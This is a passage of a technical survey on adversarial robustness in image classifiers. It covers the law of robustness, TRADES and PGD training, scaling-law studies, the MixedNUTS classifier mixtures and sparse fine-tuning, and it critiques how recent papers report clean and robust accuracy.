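The law of robustness doesn't imply a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, and fitting noise doesn't improve accuracy on new inputs. The best possible predictor has a training error at about the noise level, so the law doesn't restrict it. Bubeck and Sellke therefore mention stopping training early as a way around the law. The Lipschitz constant is also set by the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so a steep slope far from any data raises it without lowering robust accuracy.

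Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with practice in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, on the grounds that images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, n · d is about one to ten million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million.

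"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" predicts that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robust networks had at the time. This prediction assumes that the data has an effective dimension in the thousands. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40. With ImageNet's 14 million images, that estimate gives only 560 million parameters, well within the range of those networks. The prediction is therefore too uncertain to show that robust ImageNet models were too small.

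A Bayesian average of M networks with p parameters each has M · p parameters, so the law allows it to be smoother than any of its members. But with VI, the average depends only on a mean and a spread for each weight, so the law applies with about 2p parameters regardless of the number of draws. The law does not show in either case that the average is actually smoother.

### Recent extensions of the law

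*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the assumptions one at a time. For a model with K outputs, such as a classifier with K classes trained on squared error, the lower bound on L shrinks by a factor of at most √K. Another extension covers inputs less tightly concentrated than isoperimetry requires, but its conditions limit the model to fewer than 16 parameters per training example. It therefore can't show that a smooth fit needs n · d parameters when d is large. Peter proves that some such limit is unavoidable.

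Peter also describes a 2026 classification version by von Berg and colleagues, which replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, a measure closer to robust accuracy. For classifiers that fit all n training labels, this distance is at most of order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family and stands in for the parameter count. Keeping the distance constant requires p to be about n · √d, much less than n · d. Size alone may not be enough for robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which only the last layer of a network is trained, that found these models stayed non-robust however large they were.

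The law is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes that assumption, and the lower bound on L becomes proportional to n^(1/d). For MNIST, with n = 60,000 images and d = 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and even a huge increase in the number of images would hardly raise it.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to loss on new inputs under attack, a link that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. The worst-case loss on new inputs can't be below the noise level σ², because the ordinary loss can't be. On the training inputs, a model with Lipschitz constant L and ordinary training loss R has a worst-case loss of at most (√R + Lε)². A smooth model that fits the noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data, by at least

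σ² − (√R + Lε)²

If the noise level is 0.04, the training loss is 0.01 and Lε is 0.05, the difference is at least 0.0175. So smoothness doesn't undo the harm of fitting noise, even in a model with enough parameters to be smooth.

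## Experiments on training objectives and attack strength

Too little data, too small a model, or the choice of training method can make a network lose accuracy on clean images as it becomes more robust. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers keep the training images and architecture the same, change only the method, and compare clean and adversarial accuracy against a baseline trained with the same code.

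### One step of adversarial training

In PGD adversarial training, every weight update begins with an attack on the current network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings of 128 images per update, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, this budget lets the attack change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. Each step moves the pixel by 2 within that range, in the direction that raises the loss, so ten steps are enough to cross the range.

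After the attack, the training program computes the loss on the 128 perturbed images with their original labels and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It then discards the perturbed images, because the updated network needs a fresh attack. Each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' estimate that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

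The unaltered images never enter this loss, so nothing in it rewards clean accuracy directly.

### TRADES puts a weight on stability

The TRADES method of Zhang and colleagues brings the unaltered images back in:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of ( L(f(x), y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) )

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, and β is the weight they write as 1/λ. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second ignores the true label and compares the network's predictions on the perturbed and original images, so it measures stability. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. When β is very large, the best solution to the striped example is the classifier that always answers "positive".

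The attack also changes, since it now searches for the perturbation that moves the model's prediction furthest from its prediction on the original image. At the original image the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with two values of the weight β. At β = 1, the model had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. At β = 6, clean accuracy was 84.92% and robust accuracy was 56.61%. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.29% clean accuracy. The robust accuracies predate AutoAttack, so they are of historical interest.

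They also trained a ResNet-18 with ten values of the weight β. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. As β increased, each additional point of robust accuracy came with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy.

A curve like this shows what one method can do at different settings. It does not establish a general law, because another method may have a better curve. For example, TRADES with β = 1 was better on both measures than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same 20-step attack.

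The strength of the attack used during training strongly affects robustness. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented an older stability method that perturbs the training images with random noise rather than an attack. The resulting model had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy.

### The training budget

The perturbation budget can differ between training and testing. Dobriban and colleagues' analysis of Gaussian classes shows how a learner would perform if it had unlimited data and minimized robust error at its training budget. The table gives results for their 80:20 example, with every classifier tested at ε = 0.5.

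| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| 0.75 | 80.8% | 80.2% |

Training at half the attack budget used in testing gives more than half of the possible gain in robust accuracy, with less than a fifth of the loss in clean accuracy. Training above the test budget lowers both accuracies compared with training at the test budget.

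The loss of clean accuracy does not depend only on the size of the perturbation budget. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues got 99.50% clean accuracy from ordinary training and 99.48% from TRADES with β = 6. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of that budget, the loss was about ten points. MNIST is an easier task, and Yang and colleagues found that its classes are also further apart relative to the budget.

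Which images the training method perturbs also matters. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and identified the images that the network classified correctly but an attack could flip with a tenth of that budget. They then retrained with smaller perturbations, or none, for these boundary images. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation raised clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images instead clearly lowered robust accuracy.

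This makes sense if training at the full budget seldom makes the model robust on images so close to the boundary. They count as robust errors either way, and forcing the boundary around them lowers clean accuracy on nearby images. At least some of the usual loss in clean accuracy would then bring no gain in robustness.

### Early stopping, weight perturbation and smaller margins

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a form of overfitting in adversarial training, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then falls, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network as it was near the peak. They found that with early stopping alone, plain PGD training matched the gains of nearly all the newer methods of the time, including TRADES.

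Early stopping mainly protects robust accuracy, and it can slightly lower clean accuracy if clean accuracy is still improving when robust accuracy peaks. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) report results for both the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and the final checkpoint. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the best checkpoint had 58.22% clean accuracy and 24.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the final checkpoint had 58.58% and 24.23%.

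In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) attack the weights as well as the images. After the usual attack on the images, their method searches for a small change to the weights that raises the loss further, computes the update at the changed weights, and then removes the change. This favours flat regions, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Networks trained this way tend to keep more of their robustness on new images.

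In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the data than the perturbation budget requires in some directions, which reduces clean accuracy. Their method, HAT, pulls the boundary back by adding helper images to the training data. These images lie well beyond the budget in the attack direction and carry the label that an ordinarily trained network would give under attack.

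On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list 55.16% clean and 25.16% AutoAttack accuracy for weight perturbation, and 59.19% and 23.75% for HAT. Their own run of PGD training reached 56.56% and 25.02% at its best checkpoint. Compared with that run, HAT has 2.6 points more clean accuracy and 1.3 points less robust accuracy, while weight perturbation has 1.4 points less clean accuracy and almost the same robust accuracy. The comparison is rough because the figures for HAT and weight perturbation come from other papers that used different code.

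### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods, which share two authors, have been compared with matched baselines. Wang and Liu first measured how far a perturbation moves a network's logits, the raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities. When they added random noise to the inputs of an ordinarily trained network, the logits moved more on the images that the network then misclassified than on the others. When they attacked an adversarially trained network with PGD, the logits moved less on the misclassified images. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training already learns these images too well, which makes the network insensitive to perturbations that should help determine its decision boundary.

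That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. The two networks were tested on different perturbations, so the difference between them may come partly from the attack rather than the training. The misclassified images also include those that the adversarially trained network gets wrong without an attack, about a third of the total at the reported accuracies. And if an image is close to the decision boundary, an attack can succeed by changing the logits only slightly.

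The proposed remedy, RPAT, adds a loss term that penalizes uneven changes in the logits along the path from the original image to the attacked one. In practice, the term penalizes the difference between the logits at the midpoint and the average of the logits at the two ends.

Wang and colleagues' method, RAAT, gives boundary images a smaller fixed budget. It also extends consistency training, an earlier method that makes two randomly altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it. Consistency training attacks both copies and trains the model to make similar predictions for them. RAAT blends the two attacked copies and trains the model to match its prediction for the blend to its predictions for the unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

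The table gives a ResNet-18's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget, averaged over three runs. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 46.32 / 17.07 |
| PGD training with RPAT | 83.20 / 48.00 | 58.22 / 24.88 | 47.68 / 17.77 |
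| RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 46.77 / 17.88 |
| Consistency training | 83.42 / 47.72 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 46.54 / 17.60 |
| Consistency training with RPAT | 84.12 / 48.98 | 60.33 / 26.31 | 49.74 / 18.84 |

RAAT improves on PGD training on both measures for all three datasets, but its lead over plain consistency training is always under 0.3 points, about the spread between runs. Consistency training with the older RPAT term beats RAAT in every column, a comparison that Wang and colleagues do not make. They do compare the methods on top of ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages the weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-10 with a slightly different ResNet-18, adding RAAT to ReBAT raises clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

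Their theoretical support for RAAT is weaker. They argue that, in the Gaussian setting of Schmidt and colleagues, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d closes the gap between ordinary and robust generalization. That argument requires fresh examples, but the experiments use altered copies of the training images.

Wang and Liu improved both clean and robust accuracy in 20 of 24 cases, covering two norms, three datasets and four baselines. This is fairly good evidence that plain adversarial training loses some accuracy unnecessarily, though the gains are small. Their best WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 has 55.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.57% clean accuracy, which is almost eight points below the 95.29% that Zhang and colleagues got from ordinary training of that architecture.

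### Scores and attacks that flatter a method

Both recent papers rank methods by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, and this mean can hide a drop in one of the two. When Wang and Liu add RPAT to PGD training on CIFAR-100, the mean rises by 0.76 points but AutoAttack accuracy falls by 0.14 points. When they add it to TRADES on CIFAR-10, the mean rises by 0.10 points and AutoAttack accuracy falls by 0.15 points. Both drops are small enough to be noise.

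The mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy can hide much larger losses. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Wang and colleagues, RAAT has the highest mean, 42.09, although three of the nine other methods have higher AutoAttack accuracy and three different ones have higher clean accuracy. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, with 80.75% clean accuracy and no robustness, would have a mean of 40.4, higher than weight perturbation (40.16) and three more of the robust methods.

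Both papers also give the harmonic mean, 2AB/(A + B) for accuracies A and B, which would be zero for that ordinary network. Even the harmonic mean rises in the CIFAR-100 case above, so showing an improved trade-off requires both accuracies from the same network. Wang and colleagues report percentage gains for the better of two RAAT versions, chosen separately for each measure. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the gain in clean accuracy comes from a version with 87.54% clean accuracy, while the gain under AutoAttack comes from the other, which has only 82.80% clean accuracy.

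Baselines also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues report 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, while Gonçalves and colleagues report 85.04% and 44.28%. The mean of the two accuracies is almost the same in both papers, but each accuracy differs by more than two points. This difference is larger than RAAT's gain over its own baseline, so a reader comparing results across papers could easily mistake an effect of the training recipe for an effect of a new method.

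Weak attacks at test time can overstate a method's robustness even more. Gonçalves and colleagues insert a small module called A3 near the end of a network. During training, the module learns how much to scale down internal signals, using a version with the signals scaled up as a negative example. It adds only about 2% more parameters to a ResNet-18, so the architecture stays nearly the same.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
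|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| PGD training with A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| The same network with A3 switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |

A3 adds 9.5 points of robust accuracy against PGD but only 3.0 against AutoAttack. With the module switched off (last row), the network is 2.4 points more robust than the baseline under both attacks. Switching it on adds another 7.1 points against PGD but only 0.6 against AutoAttack, so most of the extra gain against PGD probably comes from making PGD's search harder.

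In the same row, the network with the module off, which has the ordinary architecture, still beats the baseline on AutoAttack accuracy without losing clean accuracy. Gonçalves and colleagues do not dwell on this result. With the module on, AutoAttack accuracy rose in all 18 of their comparisons, but clean accuracy was below the baseline in 13 of them.

### What adversarial training removes

If better objectives recover only a point or two, the rest of the lost accuracy may have depended on information that a robust network can't use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern in the input a non-robust feature if it helps to predict the label but an attacker can reverse it within the budget. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example are non-robust in this sense.

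For their main experiment, they assigned each training image a wrong target class. They perturbed a picture of a dog, for example, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". To a person, nearly every picture in this training set looks mislabelled. When they trained a new network on the set in the ordinary way, it classified unaltered test images correctly far more often than chance.

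The new network can have learned this only from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in images of real cats. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was somewhat robust, even though its training included no attacks.

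On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it discards non-robust patterns that predict the label. The experiments are strong evidence that photographs contain such patterns and that networks use them. They do not show that a classifier needs them, since the same image may contain robust features that would be enough for the same accuracy if training could find them.

Gonçalves and colleagues meant module A3 to weaken non-robust features, so it offers a small test of the idea. Clean accuracy was 85.11% with all signals in place, 85.04% when they deleted the signals that A3 had marked, and 32.40% when they kept only those signals. The network hardly needs the marked signals for clean accuracy, so they are not the valuable non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

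### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store far more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps rarely matter on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

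In one experiment, a toy network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the network stored more of them and became more vulnerable to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where it stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. In networks trained without it, the overlaps between features were about twice as large on average.

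Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a real network, so the evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other cause.

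The autoencoder result fits both superposition and the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that has discarded its non-robust features has fewer features left to rebuild, whether or not they overlapped. Another measurement fits superposition somewhat better. In the last stage of the network, a PGD attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis accept that superposition may be only one of several causes, and suggest that the mislabelled-image experiment worked because the perturbations combine overlapping but useful features.

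Whether the trade-off can be avoided depends on which explanation is right. If robustness means giving up patterns in the data that nothing else can replace, every network must lose accuracy. If it means giving up overlap between features, a robust network stores fewer features for its size. Gorton and Lewis call the resulting trade-off unavoidable, but their argument is about a network with a fixed number of units. A large enough network could avoid it by giving every feature its own direction.

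### Sensitivity in the last layer

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026; a different Wang from the two above) attributes the tension only to the final layer. The usual final layer scores each class by multiplying the internal features by a set of weights. An alternative is to use the distance from the features to the centre of each class. A small change in the features usually changes these distances by a smaller percentage than the usual scores, and Wang argues that this makes a distance-based layer more robust but less able to tell classes apart.

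The percentage change in a score does not decide the label, however. What matters is which class comes out ahead. The class with the nearest centre c is also the class with the highest value of

z · c − ½‖c‖²

where z stands for the features. This is a usual final layer with the weights c and a constant added for each class. For fixed centres, both kinds of layer can therefore draw exactly the same boundaries, and any difference in robustness has to come from the particular weights or from how well the attack works.

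Wang adds a distance-based layer, partly built from the network's predictions for the other images in the batch, to existing robust networks. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the clean accuracy of four networks by 1.1 to 2.5 points and raised their robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points. Ordinary gradient attacks fail against this design, as Wang acknowledges, so the robust accuracies were measured with a purpose-built attack that uses simpler stand-ins for the network. Someone may well find a stronger attack. Even if these gains hold up, the method trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

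## Experiments on more data, larger models and combined classifiers

Better training objectives recover only a few points of clean accuracy when the data and architecture stay the same. Other experiments give the robust model extra images, more parameters, a second network, or weights pretrained on another dataset. These models often beat older robust models on both clean and robust accuracy. That alone doesn't show that the trade-off has shrunk, because an ordinary model with the same resources might have improved just as much.

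### Unlabelled and generated images

Robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues analyzed for linear regression, trains a robust network partly on photographs labelled by an ordinary network. Some wrong labels probably do little harm, especially with TRADES, whose stability term does not use labels. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used unlabelled data this way and reached better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than labelled data alone had allowed. But an ordinary network can also learn from the guessed labels, so a fair test of how much clean accuracy is still lost to robustness has to compare the robust network with an ordinary one trained on the same data.

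Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps, can supply even more training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used such images to train robust networks. Its WideResNet-70-16 for CIFAR-100 has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% AutoAttack accuracy, according to *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). A 2020 network with the same architecture has 69.15% and 36.88%.

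These two networks may differ in more than their training images, so the diffusion model may account for only part of the six-point gains. The newer network is still 5.5 points less accurate than an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images.

A diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set has no other source of information about cats or ships. So if training on the images it generates makes a network more robust, adversarial training on the original 50,000 images must have left some of their information unused.

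### How robust accuracy grows with scale

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on model size and on the number and quality of training images. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Each image appeared about once in a training run. All the runs used TRADES with β = 5 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

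They varied the image quality by changing the generator and its number of denoising steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero when they match perfectly. For one generator, increasing the steps from five to twenty lowered the FID from 35.54 to 1.82.

For perfect synthetic images, their fitted formula for the test loss L of a network with N parameters and D training images is

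L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but the 0.48 remains. Worse images raise this floor. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than AutoAttack accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

A loss of 0.48 therefore corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%. The table gives further predictions from the published values.

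| Parameters | Training images | FID | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 5 million | 1.65 | 63% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 6.79 | 65% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 71% |
| 316 million | unlimited | 1.65 | 79% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.65 | 84% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 90% |

With the network held fixed, twenty times as many images add about eight points, and better images add about six.

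These formulas imply that the 2023 diffusion method used too large a network for its number of images. Its WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train a network with only 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%.

Their best network leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. It has 366 million parameters and learned from 300 million different synthetic images as well as the real ones. The formulas predict about 74% for it, so they seem to hold slightly beyond the range of the experiments.

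The 90% ceiling requires a much longer extrapolation. The formula gives the best network a loss of about 0.7, well above the floor. The line that converts loss into accuracy also can't stay straight down to a loss of zero, where it would give an accuracy of 126%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted another formula that puts the floor at 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to 87%. Every run used a WideResNet and the same version of TRADES, so another architecture or training method could have a different ceiling. They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, but the formulas alone don't establish this.

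The formulas better support a practical limit. Even with unlimited real images, current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match people on this test, hundreds of millions of times as many as the best network needed.

These experiments include no ordinary networks trained on the synthetic images, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust at this scale. More data and larger models have brought robust networks close to ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. But on clean images, the best one is still one to two points behind an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 trained on the 50,000 real images, even though it has far more parameters and was trained on thousands of times as many images.

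### Perturbations that change what people see

AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their research group and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, to label the altered versions. The people gave the original label 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 did so 44% of the time. Assuming the people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%.

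Bartoldson and colleagues call an altered image valid if at least two of the four raters, or one rater with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network because the image now seemed to show something else. An altered horse, for example, might look like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

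So even at the usual budget of 8/255, some perturbations are relevant in Liu's sense, at least if people decide the true class. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured don't contradict this, because they are distances between existing photographs, and the horse that looks like a dog isn't one of those.

A classifier with 100% robust accuracy would have to label a picture "horse" even when people see a dog. If real photographs of dogs sometimes look like that picture, the classifier would mislabel them, which would lower its clean accuracy, as happens with the alternating stripes. A classifier that was right on every valid image and wrong on every invalid one would have a robust accuracy of 92.7%, so the low nineties are a more sensible target than 100% at this budget.

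The exact limit is uncertain. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack doesn't explain all their mistakes. But the attack targeted the network, and perturbations chosen to mislead people might make more images invalid. The close match between the people's 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of 90% may be a coincidence.

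Invalid images also explain only part of the network's errors. Without them, its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while human robust accuracy rises to 96.46%. The network still fails on 1,902 images that people can usually recognize.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Instead of training one network to do both jobs, Bai and colleagues combine two existing networks. They add up the class probabilities from an accurate network and a robust one:

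p(x) = (1 − α) · p_accurate(x) + α · p_robust(x)

The weight α is at least ½. Before mixing, MixedNUTS turns the accurate network's output into a simple vote, with probability 1 for its preferred class and 0 for the rest. When the two networks disagree, the robust network's choice wins only if its probability is higher than the robust network's probability for the other choice by more than

(1 − α) / α

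For CIFAR-100, α is 0.986 and this threshold is 0.014. Suppose the accurate network predicts "wolf". If the robust network gives "fox" 40% and "wolf" 10%, the mixture predicts "fox". If the robust network gives them 11% and 10.5%, the mixture predicts "wolf".

This works because robust networks tend to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, even when the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones are on clean images. On clean images, the accurate network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes. Under attack, the accurate network gives wrong answers, but the robust network's confident answers outweigh them. MixedNUTS strengthens this effect by transforming the robust network's scores with a formula that shrinks the top score's lead when it is small and preserves it when it is large. The formula has only three adjustable numbers.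 A quick search sets them along with α, so neither network needs further training.

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, with ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Robust network | Accurate network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 78.92 / 59.56 | 86.18 / 0.00 | 81.48 / 58.50 |

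On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy over the robust network and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. The gains on the other two datasets are smaller. An earlier method from the same group trains a third network to adjust the mixing. With the same two networks on CIFAR-100, it reached 85.21% clean accuracy but only 38.72% robust accuracy. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest clean-accuracy gap to the best ordinary model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, but that gap of 4.27 points corresponds to the earlier method's 95.23% clean accuracy.

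The mixture is 3.3 to 8.3 points less accurate than the accurate network it contains and needs two to five times as much computation per image. The accurate networks were trained on large outside image collections, so some of the mixture's advantage over older robust networks comes from extra data.

Bai and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with two WideResNet-34-10 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained with TRADES at β = 6. On 1,000 test images, mixtures of the two achieved better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy than single networks trained with TRADES at intermediate values of β. A TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the original TRADES network, but its training schedule may not have suited its size. Some of the loss in clean accuracy from using a single TRADES network is therefore avoidable, even if the mixture doesn't avoid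 all of it.

### Why the mixture needs its own attack

Attacking the two networks separately would overstate the mixture's robustness. A perturbation might leave the robust network only slightly favoring the correct class. That counts as a failed attack on the robust network, but the mixture misclassifies the image if the same perturbation also causes the accurate network to misclassify it. The attacker therefore has to search for a single perturbation that has both effects.

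Gradient masking makes this search harder. The accurate network's vote stays constant under most tiny changes to the input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The transformation also flattens some of the robust network's scores. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth substitute for the mixture, computed gradients from it, and tested the resulting images on the real mixture.

When the attack's gradients passed through the full transformation, the CIFAR-100 mixture appeared to have 42.97% robust accuracy instead of 41.80%. This weaker test would have made the mixture look more robust than the robust network inside it. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, then found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. It found none after attacks with the improved gradients.

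### Fine-tuning pretrained vision models

Large vision models are usually pretrained on one big dataset and then fine-tuned for a new task. Adversarial fine-tuning of every weight takes a lot of memory, so several recent methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. AdvLoRA (2025), for example, applies a modified LoRA to models that process images and text.

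Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, proposed changing a small share of the original weights instead. Their method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training and records the size of each weight's gradient. It then fine-tunes only the top 5% of the weights in the main layers. In a vision transformer with 85 million parameters, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Wang, Ding and Wang expected leaving the other weights unchanged to ease the trade-off as well.

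The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy for this transformer after pretraining on ImageNet. The ordinary version presumably had ordinary fine-tuning on each dataset, since an ImageNet classifier has no outputs for the CIFAR classes.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.26 / 0.00 | 86.10 / 0.00 | 80.94 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial, all weights | 85.04 / 41.16 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 58.82 / 14.92 |
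| Adversarial, LoRA | 79.51 / 38.63 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 55.53 / 4.89 |
| Adversarial, SAFT | 82.55 / 41.61 | 62.60 / 21.80 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

SAFT is more robust than LoRA on all three datasets and nearly as robust as fine-tuning all the weights. LoRA does especially badly on Tiny ImageNet. Wang, Ding and Wang suggest that this dataset is further from the pretraining data. That explanation is odd, because Tiny ImageNet's images come from ImageNet.

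The ordinary transformer has the same architecture and pretraining, so it is a much better reference than the best model on a leaderboard. Adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights lowers clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by 22 on each of the other datasets. The drops are larger with SAFT, from 14 to 27 points, so freezing most of the weights did not preserve clean accuracy as intended. With the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10, SAFT has slightly higher clean accuracy than fine-tuning all the weights (87.00% against 86.24%) and almost the same robust accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that SAFT doesn't eliminate the trade-off.

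Another of their experiments suggests why selecting weights may not separate robustness from clean accuracy. When they set the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero in an adversarially fine-tuned transformer, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 29.82%. Setting a random 5% to zero did little damage to either. The weights that matter most for robustness evidently matter a great deal for clean accuracy too.

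Pretraining on ImageNet also gave these transformers no clear advantage in robustness. The much smaller ResNet-18 that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained with plain PGD had 46.74% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than any transformer in the table. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the transformer with all weights fine-tuned was 8 and 12 points more accurate than that ResNet-18 on clean images, but about two points less robust.

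## Theoretical arguments that Bayesian averaging removes the trade-off

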